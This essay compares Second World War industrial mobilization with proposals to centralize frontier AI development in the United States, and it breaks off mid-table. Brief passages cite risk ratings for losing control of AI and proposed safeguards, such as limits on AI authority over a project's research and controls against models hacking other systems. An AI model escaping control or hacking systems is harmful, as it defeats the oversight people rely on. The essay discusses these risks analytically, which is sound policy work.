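# What Second World War industrial mobilization teaches about centralizing frontier AI development

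## How the war economies were organized

Industrial mobilization is the shift of a country's labour, materials and factories from civilian to war production. All the major powers attempted it during the Second World War. Broadberry and Harrison estimate in *The Economics of the Second World War* that the major economies put 50 to 70 percent of their national incomes into the war, compared with 30 to 60 percent in the First World War, and that in both wars they reached the limit of what a modern economy could then sustain. Some people who want to place the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work under one national or international body now cite the Second World War as a precedent.

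### Why governments did not leave it to the market

The United States had the largest manufacturing base in the world but had to build its military almost from nothing. Its Army had fewer than 200,000 men in 1939, and troops on maneuvers used broomsticks for rifles and trucks for tanks, as Gropman recounts in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). American firms built 4.7 million cars in 1937 but only 3,100 aircraft. Mobilization meant getting car makers to build aircraft engines and tanks, and finding the machine tools, metals, rubber and trained workers that this required.

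In principle, a government can place orders and wait for high prices to draw in factories and workers. Rubber shows why few officials trusted that method. Before the war, most American rubber came from plantations in the Far East. According to Rockoff's *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate* (2016), its low price discouraged tire companies from investing in synthetic rubber, and neither the companies nor the government paid for an adequate stockpile. The price reflected how much rubber was on sale but took little account of the risk of losing the supply. Then Japan cut it off, and by 1945 American consumption of natural rubber had fallen to about 14 percent of its 1941 level.

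Manufacturers also had good reasons to hesitate. The boom and bust of the First World War had hurt many of them, and with civilian customers returning, they feared building plants for a war that might never come. Car executives argued that converting part of a factory was inefficient and that they should keep making cars until they had to switch completely. Rockoff considers this argument self-serving but somewhat logical, since a busy factory already has its workers and managers in place.

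The government also could not rely on prices to decide whose order came first. The Army, the Navy and Lend-Lease (the program that supplied American allies) were all spending public money, and bidding against each other for the same steel would mostly have raised its price. William Janeway, writing for Project Syndicate in 2020, describes ranking these competing orders as the central supply problem of the American war effort. Donald Nelson, the Sears executive who later ran war production, wrote that the hardest lesson of 1941 was that "a lot of money was not enough".

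The American government relied heavily on profit to draw firms into war work. It signed cost-plus contracts, which repaid a firm's expenses and added a profit, and it let firms write off war plants against tax over five years. From the summer of 1941 it also issued limitation orders, which first restricted and then banned the production of cars, refrigerators and many other consumer goods. Manufacturers therefore risked little by taking war work and had fewer and fewer other products they could make. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought a capitalist country preparing for war had to "let business make money out of the process". It is hard to know how much slower mobilization would have been under prices alone, because no major power tried to fight the war that way.

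### Five things a government can centralize

Calling a war economy "centralized" is not very informative until one knows which decisions moved to the center. Five kinds of decision matter here:

- Goals: what to build, how much of it and by when. In January 1942 President Roosevelt set a goal of 60,000 aircraft for that year and 125,000 for the next.
- Inputs: who gets scarce steel, labour, fuel or machine tools. An authority can issue priority ratings, which move an order up the queue, or allocations, which grant a fixed quantity.
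- Production: who runs the factories from day to day, hires the workers and chooses the suppliers.
- Research: which technical problems scientists and engineers work on, and who directs and pays them.
- Ownership: who holds title to the plants and what comes out of them, and so who keeps them when the emergency ends.

A government can take over any one of these without taking over the others. It can decide how much copper a firm receives without owning any of the firm. It can also own every factory and still fail to coordinate them, as the Soviet Union did in 1941.

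### Five countries, five mixtures

The spending shares below come from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*.

| Country | Main planning body | Peak share of national income spent on war | Who owned the factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | War Production Board, from January 1942 | 42–45% (1944) | Mostly private firms; the state financed most new war plants and owned many |
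| Britain | War Cabinet committees, chiefly the Lord President's | 55% (1943) | Mostly private firms; the state owned ordnance works and many new plants |
| Germany | No single body; the Ministry of Armaments was the strongest from 1942 | 70% (1943) | Mostly private firms, with some large state concerns |
| Soviet Union | State Defense Committee, with the planning agency Gosplan | 61% (1942–43) | The state |
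| Japan | Cabinet Planning Board, then the Ministry of Munitions from late 1943 | 76% (1944) | Mostly private firms, alongside army and navy arsenals |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. The Soviet figure uses constant prewar prices, the British and Japanese figures use the prices of the day, and the definition of national income varies by country. Harrison thinks the German share probably reached three quarters in 1944. A high share also measures how much a country sacrificed, not how well its mobilization worked. Japan's share peaked in a final, desperate effort just before its economy collapsed.

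Britain centralized goals and inputs through committees. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) describes a British economy in which officials rather than prices allocated workers, raw materials, investment goods and all foreign trade. Sir John Anderson presided over the system, first as Lord President and later as Chancellor of the Exchequer. Much of it was based on earlier study of what had gone wrong in 1914–18. *World War II* (Harrison, 2019), a set of lecture slides, lists control plans for each foodstuff, a labour ministry to arbitrate between rival claims on manpower, and "shadow factories", reserve plants that the state paid for and private firms typically managed. The main exception to government by committee was Lord Beaverbrook, Minister of Aircraft Production in 1940–41, who believed that "Committees take the punch out of war". Contemporaries credited him with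 near-magical results, but later analysis gives more of the credit to factories and programs that his predecessors had started, and suggests that his methods may have disrupted other industries.

The Soviet state already owned all of industry when Germany invaded in June 1941, but it had no coordinated war economy for about the next eighteen months. Stalin put Beria in charge of armaments and ammunition, Malenkov of aircraft, Molotov of tanks and Kaganovich of the railways, and each pushed his own sector by decree. Moscow controlled a few essentials and told everyone else to rely on local resources. Local people carried out much of the evacuation of factories without Moscow's permission. By the end of 1941 weapons output had multiplied, but Harrison judged in a 1988 article that everything else was in "an utter shambles". Steel, coal, electricity, and food and housing for workers had become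 as urgent as weapons. It took until the end of 1942 for a new Operations Bureau to bring these competing priorities together.

In Germany, Hermann Göring was in charge of aircraft, Walther Funk of the civilian economy, General Georg Thomas of military procurement, and Fritz Todt and then Albert Speer of the Ministry of Armaments. Speer's policy illustrates why the five kinds need separating. He wanted central control of inputs, but he made production less centralized by continuing Todt's policy of moving procurement management from military administrators to committees of industrialists. He never won control of labour, which stayed with his rival Fritz Sauckel.

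Japan's army and navy pressed their own goals on the civilian government. Their chiefs sat in the Cabinet and blocked budgets that fell short of their demands, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum. In February 1936, army officers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who had resisted them. Economic controls became highly centralized during the war, but private companies continued to organize production. In a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's volume, Tetsuji Okazaki attributes the growth of aircraft output at one Mitsubishi plant to the network of parts suppliers the company itself assembled.

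Research is harder to compare across countries. The United States directed and financed a large part of its wartime research through the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency that placed contracts with universities and firms. The government chose the research problems centrally but left the work in existing laboratories. Harrison's 1998 survey notes that the war raised research spending everywhere, but that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union directed it more centrally toward national goals, while German spending went more toward spreading the capacity to innovate through industry.

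### How the United States arrived at the War Production Board

American planners had expected to do better than trial and error. After the disorganized mobilization of 1917–18, Congress made the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for planning industrial mobilization, and military staff produced successive plans between 1930 and 1939. The plans called for powerful central agencies to take over on "M-Day", the first day of mobilization, which the planners assumed would coincide with a declaration of war. Roosevelt never used the last version, which ran to 18 pages plus annexes. Labour leaders, farm spokesmen and many of his own supporters opposed it, critics saw it as a scheme to drag the country into war, and he did not want to give the military so much power over the economy.

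In August 1939 Roosevelt allowed the creation of a War Resources Board to review the plan, under Edward Stettinius, the chairman of United States Steel. The board had no members from labour or agriculture. It endorsed most of the plan, but by November Roosevelt had dissolved it and classified its report.

The fall of the Low Countries and France forced another attempt. In May 1940 Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission under a 1916 law, so he did not have to ask Congress. Its seven advisers covered industrial materials, production, labour, prices, farming, transport and consumers, but they had no chairman and no decision-making power. The president called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told the commission which types to build. It still worked out the five-year tax write-off for war plants, which cleared the Senate Finance Committee by 11 to 10, and began to bring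 the car industry into aircraft production.

In January 1941 Roosevelt set up the Office of Production Management under William Knudsen, formerly of General Motors, and the union leader Sidney Hillman. From March it ordered producers of aluminum, and then of copper, steel and other materials, to fill defense orders first. Knudsen could only advise the president on wider questions of priority. In April Roosevelt made another office, under the economist Leon Henderson, responsible for prices and civilian supply. When Henderson ordered a cut in car production that July, the Office of Production Management claimed that the power was its own. Roosevelt settled the dispute in August by moving civilian supply to Knudsen's office.

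Roosevelt then added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, with Nelson in charge. The arrangement was awkward because the new board was part of the Office of Production Management but also stood above it on priorities, which made Nelson both Knudsen's subordinate and his superior. In October 1941 the board stopped nonessential construction and told manufacturers to take copper out of almost all civilian products. But officials who disliked a decision could still appeal to a department secretary and then to the president.

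Roosevelt created the War Production Board (WPB) on January 16, 1942, about six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor and 29 months after the War Resources Board was set up. Its chairman, Nelson, could set production policy, grant priorities and allocate materials and plants, and the other members could only advise him. The WPB, which grew to some 20,000 staff, could force any producer to accept a war order and could requisition property. But Nelson let the Army and Navy keep buying their own weapons, and in March and April 1942 he gave up much of his power over military priorities. A Senate committee under Harry Truman argued a year later that he could have taken over all military procurement and avoided many of his troubles. Gropman doubts this, since the services had bought their own weapons for well over a century and would have resisted the change in the middle of a war.

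The WPB's main tool for controlling inputs, the Controlled Materials Plan, took effect in 1943. In May of that year, almost four years after the first board was set up, Roosevelt completed the structure by putting James Byrnes at the head of an Office of War Mobilization. The office had the president's explicit backing to settle disputes between agencies.

Gropman thinks the mobilization could have been more efficient, and notes that Roosevelt returned in 1943 to something close to the plan he had discarded in 1939. He attributes the delay largely to politics and, drawing on the historian Robert Cuff, argues that Roosevelt had to hold his electoral coalition together and bargain with industrialists who opposed government control. Roosevelt probably could not have set up a single strong agency before Pearl Harbor, but that does not explain why he let rival agencies fight each other for another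 seventeen months afterward. Munitions output still more than tripled during 1941 under the weak agencies.

Private firms ran most production in the United States throughout the war. After the last civilian car came off the assembly line on February 10, 1942, the car companies used their own managers and engineers to make more than half of the country's aircraft engines and 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts. International Silver, a tableware company, switched to making surgical instruments and automatic rifles. Businessmen also filled the government agencies, many for a token salary of a dollar a year. The historian Paul Koistinen objects that these men brought the outlook of their firms into government, and that the largest corporations received the overwhelming share of the contracts. Gropman accepts the point about contracts but asks where else the government could have turned. Ownership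 changed more than management, because the government paid for most new war plants after Pearl Harbor.

### Frontier AI, compute and model weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A developer trains such a model by passing enormous amounts of text, images and computer code through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Training and running it both take compute, the processing power of specialized chips that developers gather by the thousand in data centers. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and several firms in China. The main reason is that few organizations can raise enough money to pay for the chips, the electricity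 and many failed experiments before they have anything to sell. Advanced chips are also scarce, since one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, and so are people who have worked on very large training runs.

Unlike tanks, model weights are extremely expensive to produce the first time and cost almost nothing to copy. Controlling them therefore depends on preventing theft as well as on legal title. Otherwise, the five kinds of decision carry over to AI fairly directly. Compute is the scarce input, as steel and copper were, and a government could ration it among companies without owning any models. It could also own the weights and pay a company to do the training.

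## What the proposals for a central AI project would centralize

Proposals to bring American frontier AI under central direction are usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. They differ widely in which decisions they would move to the federal government. Most aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, or at superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

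### Four versions of a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI lab employee, gave the idea its best-known form in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He leaves the legal form open, but says it could be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and expects the project to be underway sometime between late 2026 and 2028. Roosevelt's officials hid the Manhattan Project from almost all of Congress, but Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

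The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the top recommendation of its 2024 annual report, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The Commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest rank in the modern successor to the wartime priority system, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, companies would still do the work.

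Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a US National Project and then argue against it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They imagine the US government racing to develop advanced AI and then taking control of AI development worldwide, building on scenarios by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. One question they leave open is how the project would bring in other domestic and foreign developers.

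Benson Pham's proposal, in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, is the least centralized. His National AGI Consortium would speed up energy permits and grid connections and arrange shared access to computing through the national laboratories. It would also pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as standards for testing models and methods for understanding how they work. Companies would hold a majority of its board seats and match the federal money. The consortium could not develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

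Pham says he modeled the consortium partly on the WPB, but it would have none of the WPB's powers to compel producers. It looks much more like his other example, SEMATECH, a group of fourteen American chipmakers formed in the 1980s to catch up with Japan. The members and the Defense Department each paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the members chose the research. Pham credits SEMATECH with restoring American leadership in chips by the early 1990s, but Japan's economy also slumped in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the recovery was due to SEMATECH.

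The table compares three of the proposals across the five kinds of decision. "Production" here means training and running models. Barnett and Scher's scenario is close to Aschenbrenner's but adds control over foreign developers.

| Decision | Aschenbrenner | US-China Commission | Pham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Government: reach superintelligence first and use it for defense | Congress: win the race to AGI | Companies, with Congress setting broad aims |
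| Inputs | Government funds and pools chips, power and data centers | Top priority rating for AI supplies, plus federal contracts | Consortium helps with permits, grid connections and shared computing |
| Production | One merged project under a government chain of command | Companies under contract | Companies |
| Research | One core team at a secure site | Companies under contract | Companies, with some shared research on safety and testing |
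| Ownership | Undecided, possibly a joint venture | Not addressed | Companies |

### Speed, security and safety

Advocates of a central project most often cite competition with China. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and wants the best scientists and every available chip in one effort. Pham writes that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones from years to months, and that in 2025 Beijing set up a trillion-yuan ($138 billion) fund for advanced technology. He also reports that new American data centers can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Merging AI companies would not fix that delay, because it would not supply the permits and power lines the data centers need.

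Some people accept that there is a race but still oppose a central project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a contest over who can build the most infrastructure would favor China, which plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is adding electricity generation at five times the American rate. Politicians have used the race to argue for less government as well as more. An article in Lawfare, which disputes that the race must be won at all costs, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

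The Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany, but Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Speer and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. The Americans did not know this, and fear of a Nazi bomb kept driving their work. China's progress in AI is easier to follow, because Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download and test, though a secret military program would be much harder to detect.

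Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. If a rival stole a model's weights, a lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars could disappear at once. He doubts a private company could ever withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protecting the weights would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure government facilities and physical defense of the data centers, much of which he thinks only the government can provide.

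This is a strong argument for government involvement in security but a weaker one for a single project. The government already imposes security rules on rival defense contractors without merging them, and it could do something similar with AI companies. A merger would leave fewer places to guard, but it would also put every important secret where one spy might reach it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union despite the secrecy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it.

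On safety, Aschenbrenner worries that competing domestic companies will rush through the most dangerous period because each fears that the others will not wait. A single project with a comfortable lead could give up some of that lead to be more careful, for instance by delaying a training run by three months after an ambiguous test result. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions, though he admits that he is "not confident" a government project would handle them competently.

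Barnett and Scher assess the same tradeoff by rating the risks in each of their scenarios. They rate the risk of misuse under a US National Project as low, since fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, and they count the ability to impose safeguards centrally as an advantage. But they rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of locking in a bad political order as high. Compared with the national project, they rate light regulation as equally likely to lead to loss of control, more likely to lead to misuse (high) and less likely to lead to war or lock-in (both medium). These are the judgments of two researchers who favor an international halt, and someone who expects a government to use its lead cautiously would rate the project's risk of loss of control lower.

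A central project's caution would depend partly on rules that nobody has yet adopted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests some. A board would approve limits on how much authority AI systems could have over the project's own research, and oversight would increase as AI sped that research up. A separate team would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI. Another team would prepare for stolen weights, foreign military threats and attempts to seize power from inside the project. The WPB had little reason to plan for that last possibility, because control of materials such as copper would not have enabled anyone to take over the government.

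### What Washington controlled by December 2026

The United States had not set up anything like Aschenbrenner's project by December 2026, but it had four arrangements that people sometimes describe as steps toward one.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has the most direct connection to the wartime precedent: the order describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy is combining the country's seventeen national laboratories, federal supercomputers and large scientific datasets into one AI platform for scientific research. This centralizes some research and inputs, but largely those the government already owned or paid for. Pham notes that the mission has no mechanism for coordinating the private companies that build frontier models.

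The government has more influence over when those companies release their models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. It is hard to tell how the system works because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

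Control over model releases does not fit neatly into any of the five kinds of decision. The closest wartime equivalents are probably the limitation orders on civilian goods, which freed metal and factories that the government then directed into weapons. But when the Commerce Department blocks a release, the developer keeps its chips and researchers and decides how to use them.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that he prefers for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that he signed an order the same day to replace the older term. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

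- controls on each model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including measures to stop it hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility that the measures will eventually become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the Accord, each company keeps its own goals, chips, research and weights.

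Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

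Roosevelt's National Defense Advisory Commission was similarly weak in May 1940, and twenty months later the country had the War Production Board. The Force could develop in the same way, but Roosevelt needed the attack on Pearl Harbor and had to replace several agencies first. At the end of 2026 the US government could delay a model's release, but it did not ration chips among American labs, choose their research or run their training.

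### Whether the atomic bomb is the right precedent

Adam Tooze, a historian of the German war economy, thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project is a mistake. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), which accompanied an October article in the Financial Times, he argues that people tend to choose historical analogies with reassuring endings, and talk much more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima.

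Tooze's main objection is that the bomb's makers worked for the state, while today's technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The sums involved in AI support his argument. Basu reported that in late September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Dependence on investors is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's safety argument, because the leaders of a central project that delayed a training run by three months might have to justify the delay to millions of shareholders as well as to the president.

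The best reply to Tooze's argument is that the rest of the war economy ran on profit, as Stimson thought it had to. By 1944 more than two fifths of American national income was going to the war, so ending that spending was also an economic risk. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to using the bomb as a precedent than to using industrial mobilization in general. Even so, one important difference is that the wartime government paid for most of the new war plants, while private investors have paid for most of the AI data centers and expect a return. A government that wanted control would have to compensate them, share the profits or face their opposition, which is one reason some proposals consider nationalization or public equity stakes.

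Rebecca Gibbons is more sympathetic to the nuclear analogy, but thinks it often misleads. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she notes how common it has become in government, where Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds it useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. Just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a model would come later and through its users. Unlike nuclear weapons, the best models are available to the public, because AI companies sell access to them.

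Aschenbrenner agrees that no chief executive should have this power, but thinks the government should. He argues that courts, laws, checks and balances and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Gibbons's nuclear example makes this argument less reassuring, because most Americans are uneasy about the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit it. A central project would replace several competing executives with one chain of command that presumably ends with the same president. The research group Forethought examines the danger of concentrating power this way in its analysis of a single Western project.

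Gibbons's point about public release has a simpler answer. If most of the danger comes from what users do with a model, the government can control its release without taking over the research, as it did somewhat crudely in June 2026. Controlling release would not help if developers lost control of a model before releasing it, or if a foreign agency stole it.

Chessen and Martell, writing for Lawfare, would keep a large national program but model it on Apollo. Chessen is a technology fellow at RAND, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost around 0.4 percent of gross domestic product a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to one use, whereas AGI would have uses across the economy, and they expect the country that applies it most widely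 to gain more than one that merely invents it. They also think secrecy would destroy public trust. They attribute the public's loss of trust in nuclear power, which has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, to its association with weapons and to fear of radiation.

Their program would centralize some goals and a good deal of funding. It would pay for new energy supplies, national datasets, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also help schools and small businesses use AI. The comparison with Apollo has its own weaknesses, because Apollo had one overriding goal and one customer, and most of its civilian benefits were by-products. Chessen and Martell want openness, but they also describe the most expensive models as national assets that need protection from theft. A program could probably publish its safety research and keep its models'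 weights secret, but it would have to decide which of its other discoveries to publish.

The National Interest (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project drew on decades of open science and cooperation with allies, especially Britain, as well as three years of secret work. The usual story of the bomb also leaves out this long preparation. An advocate of a central AI project could reply that AI has already had its open period, and that the labs now know enough for a final push. But then centralizing would bring only a one-time gain. If later progress depended on ideas that nobody had yet published, secrecy could slow it down.

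Mass production is probably a closer precedent for much of the work. A large data center needs huge numbers of nearly identical chips, along with transformers, cables and generators, and the companies that make them also have civilian customers. Deciding who gets this equipment first resembles the WPB's task of allocating steel and copper much more than the work at Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner himself points out that the B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. Boeing built it in partnership with the military and later used what it had learned from its bombers in the 707 airliner.

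The wartime contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development may be the better guide for research. Contracts that leave scientists in their existing laboratories suit a general technology that several labs are already developing.

Aircraft manufacturers learned by building thousands of copies of the same design, but a developer trains each model only once, so lessons about mass production apply mainly to chips and data centers. The bomb is the closer comparison for model weights, because one theft could give away the whole result. A government could therefore guard the weights as it tried to guard the bomb, ration chips as the War Production Board rationed copper, and leave the research to several competing labs.

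## Deciding whether central control would help

Splitting the decisions in this way relies on analogies with particular wartime programs. Economists have also tried to work out in general when a central authority does better than separate firms, and an official can apply their tests before building anything. The tests concern how to get the most from scarce resources, which was the War Production Board's main job. They don't cover who should own a powerful technology.

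### Knowledge that never reaches the center

The best-known argument against central planning is in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945). Hayek observed that the facts needed to divide up a country's resources are spread among millions of people, who each know only a few of them and whose knowledge is often incomplete or contradictory. If one mind had all the relevant facts, dividing up the resources would be a matter of pure logic.

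Much of this knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A foreman knows which machine is idle, and a shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty. Such facts change daily and rarely appear in statistics, because a statistician has to count two lathes as the same even if one is idle and the other has months of work waiting. Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

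That person still needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought he could learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers who have never heard of the mine then use less tin and look for substitutes, whose prices rise in turn.

Prices are less informative in a war economy. Manufacturers normally learn from prices how much other buyers want something, but in a war the main buyer is the government, which decides centrally how badly it wants tanks. Governments also froze many prices to hold down inflation, and a frozen price can't rise when a new shortage appears. Hayek himself conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, and that planning would be much easier if officials could set plans far in advance and keep to them.

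Officials can ask the people on the spot for the local knowledge Hayek described, but those people may slant their answers because they want things from the officials. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) models a company in which each manager knows the conditions in one division and favors that division. As coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. Leaving decisions to them can therefore work better than having headquarters decide, even when coordination matters a great deal. An AI company that had to ask Washington for chips would have a similar reason to exaggerate its needs.

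### Fixing a quantity or fixing a price

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) addresses the narrower question of how a government should control the output of a good once it has decided to do so. It can order a fixed quantity, or it can announce a price and let producers decide how much to make. If officials knew all the costs and benefits, they could get the same result either way. When they are unsure of the costs, ordering a quantity guarantees the output at an unknown expense. Setting a price limits what producers will spend on the last unit, but officials can't be sure how much will be made.

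Weitzman's formula for the advantage of using a price is:

Δ = (σ² / 2C″²) × (B″ + C″)

- Δ is the expected net gain from naming a price instead of ordering a quantity. If it is negative, the quantity order is better.
- σ² is the variance of cost shocks, meaning the average squared error in the officials' estimate of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit).
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. It is normally negative, because each extra unit is worth less than the one before.
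- C″ is the slope of marginal cost. It is positive, because each extra unit costs more than the one before.

The choice therefore depends on which slope is steeper. Greater uncertainty about costs raises the stakes but does not change the answer.

Ball bearings, one of Weitzman's own examples, show how fixing a quantity can work better than fixing a price. Tank production stops without them, while surplus bearings sit in a warehouse. Suppose that each extra thousand bearings adds $1 to marginal cost (C″ = 1) and takes $4 off marginal benefit (B″ = −4). Officials are wrong about marginal cost by $2 in either direction, so σ² is 4. Then Δ = (4/2) × (−4 + 1) = −6, which means that fixing the price is $6,000 worse than fixing the quantity. If costs are $2 higher than expected, manufacturers who receive a fixed price make 2,000 fewer bearings, and the army loses $6,000 more than they save.

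A food crop gives the opposite result. The costs and uncertainty are the same, but marginal benefit falls by only 50 cents for each extra thousand sacks (B″ = −0.5), because people who cannot get potatoes can eat bread. Δ = (4/2) × (−0.5 + 1) = 1, so setting a price is better by $1,000. If costs rise, farmers grow less, and what they save is worth more than the missing potatoes.

Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, notes that British and American farmers grew more in wartime when their governments paid them more. In the First World War the Russian, Austrian and German governments held food prices down, and peasants kept their crops for themselves. Using prices to control production therefore doesn't help if the price is badly wrong.

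Setting prices looks better than setting quantities when many independent producers make the same good, because a single price shifts work toward those with the lowest costs. If factories are already at full capacity, the choice hardly matters, since neither a higher price nor a bigger order would raise output much. Weitzman also thought a badly chosen price was more likely to cause a disaster than a badly chosen quantity, which gives cautious officials a reason to prefer quantities. He pointed out that companies almost never use prices to run their own departments. Ford and General Motors tried it on a limited scale in the 1960s and gave it up.

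The formula assumes that both slopes are roughly constant near the target, that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits, and that officials cannot immediately correct a bad instruction. It also assumes that a central authority is in charge and roughly knows the slopes, so it is more useful for choosing how to control something than for deciding whether to control it.

### Urgency, duplication and delay

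Even if separate firms eventually find a better answer than officials would, a country at war may not be able to wait. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, model this tradeoff with two firms, either of which could build something society needs only once. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. A firm with low costs has more to gain, so it tends to start first, while a firm with high costs waits to see what the other does. Decentralization makes use of private information in this way, but two low-cost firms may both build, and two high-cost firms may both wait. A central planner who knows nothing about either firm's costs can at least pick one and tell it to start.

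Suppose the project is worth $100 million if someone starts it now and nothing otherwise, and that each firm is equally likely to have costs of $30 million or $40 million. A quarter of the time, both firms have low costs and both build, for a net gain of $40 million. Half the time, only one builds, and the gain is $70 million. In the remaining quarter, nobody builds. The average gain is $45 million. A planner who tosses a coin to choose the firm pays $35 million on average and gains $65 million.

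If the possible costs are instead $10 million and $80 million, the two firms acting separately gain an average of $65 million and the planner only $55 million, because picking the wrong firm is now so expensive. Urgency therefore favours central control only if picking the wrong firm does not cost too much more than picking the right one.

Several of the model's assumptions are favourable to central control:

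- A second project adds nothing. This is often wrong in research, where a second method is insurance against the failure of the first.
- The firms cannot settle the matter between themselves, for instance by one paying the other to stay out.
- The planner already knows what to build.
- The planner acts instantly, and the chosen firm obeys.

The last assumption did not hold for Roosevelt's officials, who spent more than two years working out who could give orders to whom. A government that still has to create its central authority should count the time this takes as part of the delay. Bolton and Farrell also found that the coordination problems disappear when there are very many firms and everyone knows how costs are distributed among them. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so this result probably does not apply.

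### Testing the theories on five war economies

In his 1998 survey, Harrison argues that the more centralized countries did not consistently mobilize more of their economies for war. Historians once thought they had, and the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States seemed to fit that pattern, in that order. Harrison argues that the pattern breaks down on a closer look and when Germany and Japan are added, based on his figures for the largest shift each country made toward war within two years.

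| Country | Largest two-year rise in war's share of national income | Central coordination at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 44 percentage points (1940–42) | Poor until late 1942, despite state ownership |
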